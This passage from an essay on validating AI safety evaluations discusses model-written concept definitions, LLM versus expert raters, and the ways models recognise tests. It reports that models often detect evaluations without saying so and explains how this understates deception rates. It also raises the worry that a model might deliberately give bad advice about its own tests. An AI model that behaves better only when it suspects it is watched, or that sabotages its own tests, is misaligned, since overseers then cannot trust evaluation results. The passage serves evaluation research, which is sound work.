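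Models may help write the definitions. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, used OpenAI's o3 to turn two broad concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, into detailed specifications. They tried a single prompt and a method in which copies of o3 reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts, and drafted and criticized the specification. For comparison, the team converted a published paper on each concept into the same format. One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5.

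| Concept and source | Clarity | Ease of measurement | Fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric, several copies of o3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate-based rhetoric, single prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate-based rhetoric, published paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digital empathy, several copies of o3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Digital empathy, single prompt | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Digital empathy, published paper | 2 | 2 | 1 |

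The AI-assisted specifications scored at least as well as the converted papers, except on the clarity of the digital empathy specification, where the version written by several copies of o3 scored lower. Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating this as a win for AI, since the papers were not written for this format. The experts found circular definitions, such as one that defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity, and lists of protected groups that did not match the definition above them.

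The low clarity scores also tell us something about LLM raters. In the version with several copies of o3, one copy had already scored each draft on the same worksheet the experts used, and another had revised it in response. Each expert still gave the resulting specification the lowest possible score for clarity. This is the closest the field comes to comparing a model's review of content with an expert's. The evidence is weak because it covers only two specifications by a 2025 model, each rated by a single expert who was also a co-author. A second expert might not have agreed.

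### Tests that the model recognizes

People are usually told when they are answering a questionnaire, but many safety scenarios work only if the tested model believes they are real, or at least behaves as it would if they were. Models already commonly recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

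Suppose a model would deceive its user in 10% of real situations like those in a test, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the scenarios as tests, it will deceive in only 2% of them. The result would understate the rate of deception fivefold, even if every scenario had an I-CVI of 1.00. Raters who read a scenario's text may not foresee this, because recognition depends on the model as well as the wording. A newer model may recognize a scenario that last year's model did not, so experts' approval can become outdated even if the scenario stays the same.

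*Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a 2026 project that builds on Petri, cites evidence that when models are less aware of being tested, Claude models misbehave more and some other models behave better.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from sloppy simulation, such as an implausible user or a tool that contradicts itself, and developers can remove them. Others are part of the situation the test requires, such as unusual access to secret information. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a classifier, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's messages for realism and can trigger a rewrite. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced awareness of the test by a median of 47%.

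More realism can also make a scenario less relevant. Some tested models took fewer unrequested actions after the realism changes. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a likely reason: the models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now appeared later and among more mundane material. A model that never notices a double payment, for example, cannot show honesty or deception about it. Raters of realism and raters of relevance may therefore want opposite changes to the same scenario, and a single approval vote would hide the conflict.

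A model being tested may judge the realism of its tests better than any human expert. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, the tested model criticized each of the auditor's proposed messages and chose the most realistic version. The researchers then showed the model a test transcript and a transcript of real use and asked it to pick the real one. The share of test transcripts it mistook for real ones tripled for three of the four models but stayed below 50%, the level expected from guessing. This comparison has a known right answer, like a test with control items, but the answer concerns realism, not deception. The researchers also warn that a future model might deliberately give poor advice about its own tests.

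### The case for models as raters

Human panels cannot read everything that automated tools produce, so in practice items that a model doesn't rate often get no rating. Gupta and colleagues ran four suites of 100 conversations on 16 models, three times each, which makes 19,200 conversations. They needed only a few days to devise and generate the suites. Even the fixed set of 24,500 questions from 2022 would take a panel of ten about 4,000 hours of combined work if each member spent one minute per question.

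Models are also trained on text from many fields. This may help when a scenario involves bookkeeping, hospital routines and computer security, since few alignment researchers know all three. A model could flag that an accountant would normally see a double payment in a different record, or that a manager's request makes no sense. A person can easily check such objections, so they can be useful even if the model's overall votes are unreliable.

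Using a judge of the same kind as the tested system is particularly risky. If a company has trained its models to regard leaving out a known fault as acceptable, one of those models might, as a judge, reject scenarios about omission as irrelevant to deception. The test would then lose items that the tested system would fail. Petri's use of judges from three companies reduces this risk in response grading but does not remove it, because different companies' models share many errors.

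The experts' ratings of the 274 value-alignment statements would be a good starting point for the missing comparison. Researchers could give several models the same definition and response scale, calculate each item's I-CVI separately for experts and models, and check how many of the 168 rejected statements the models also reject. For safety scenarios, they would need a pool with planted faults, such as plain, ordered and crime-story versions of many situations. They would also need expert raters who had not written the scenarios.
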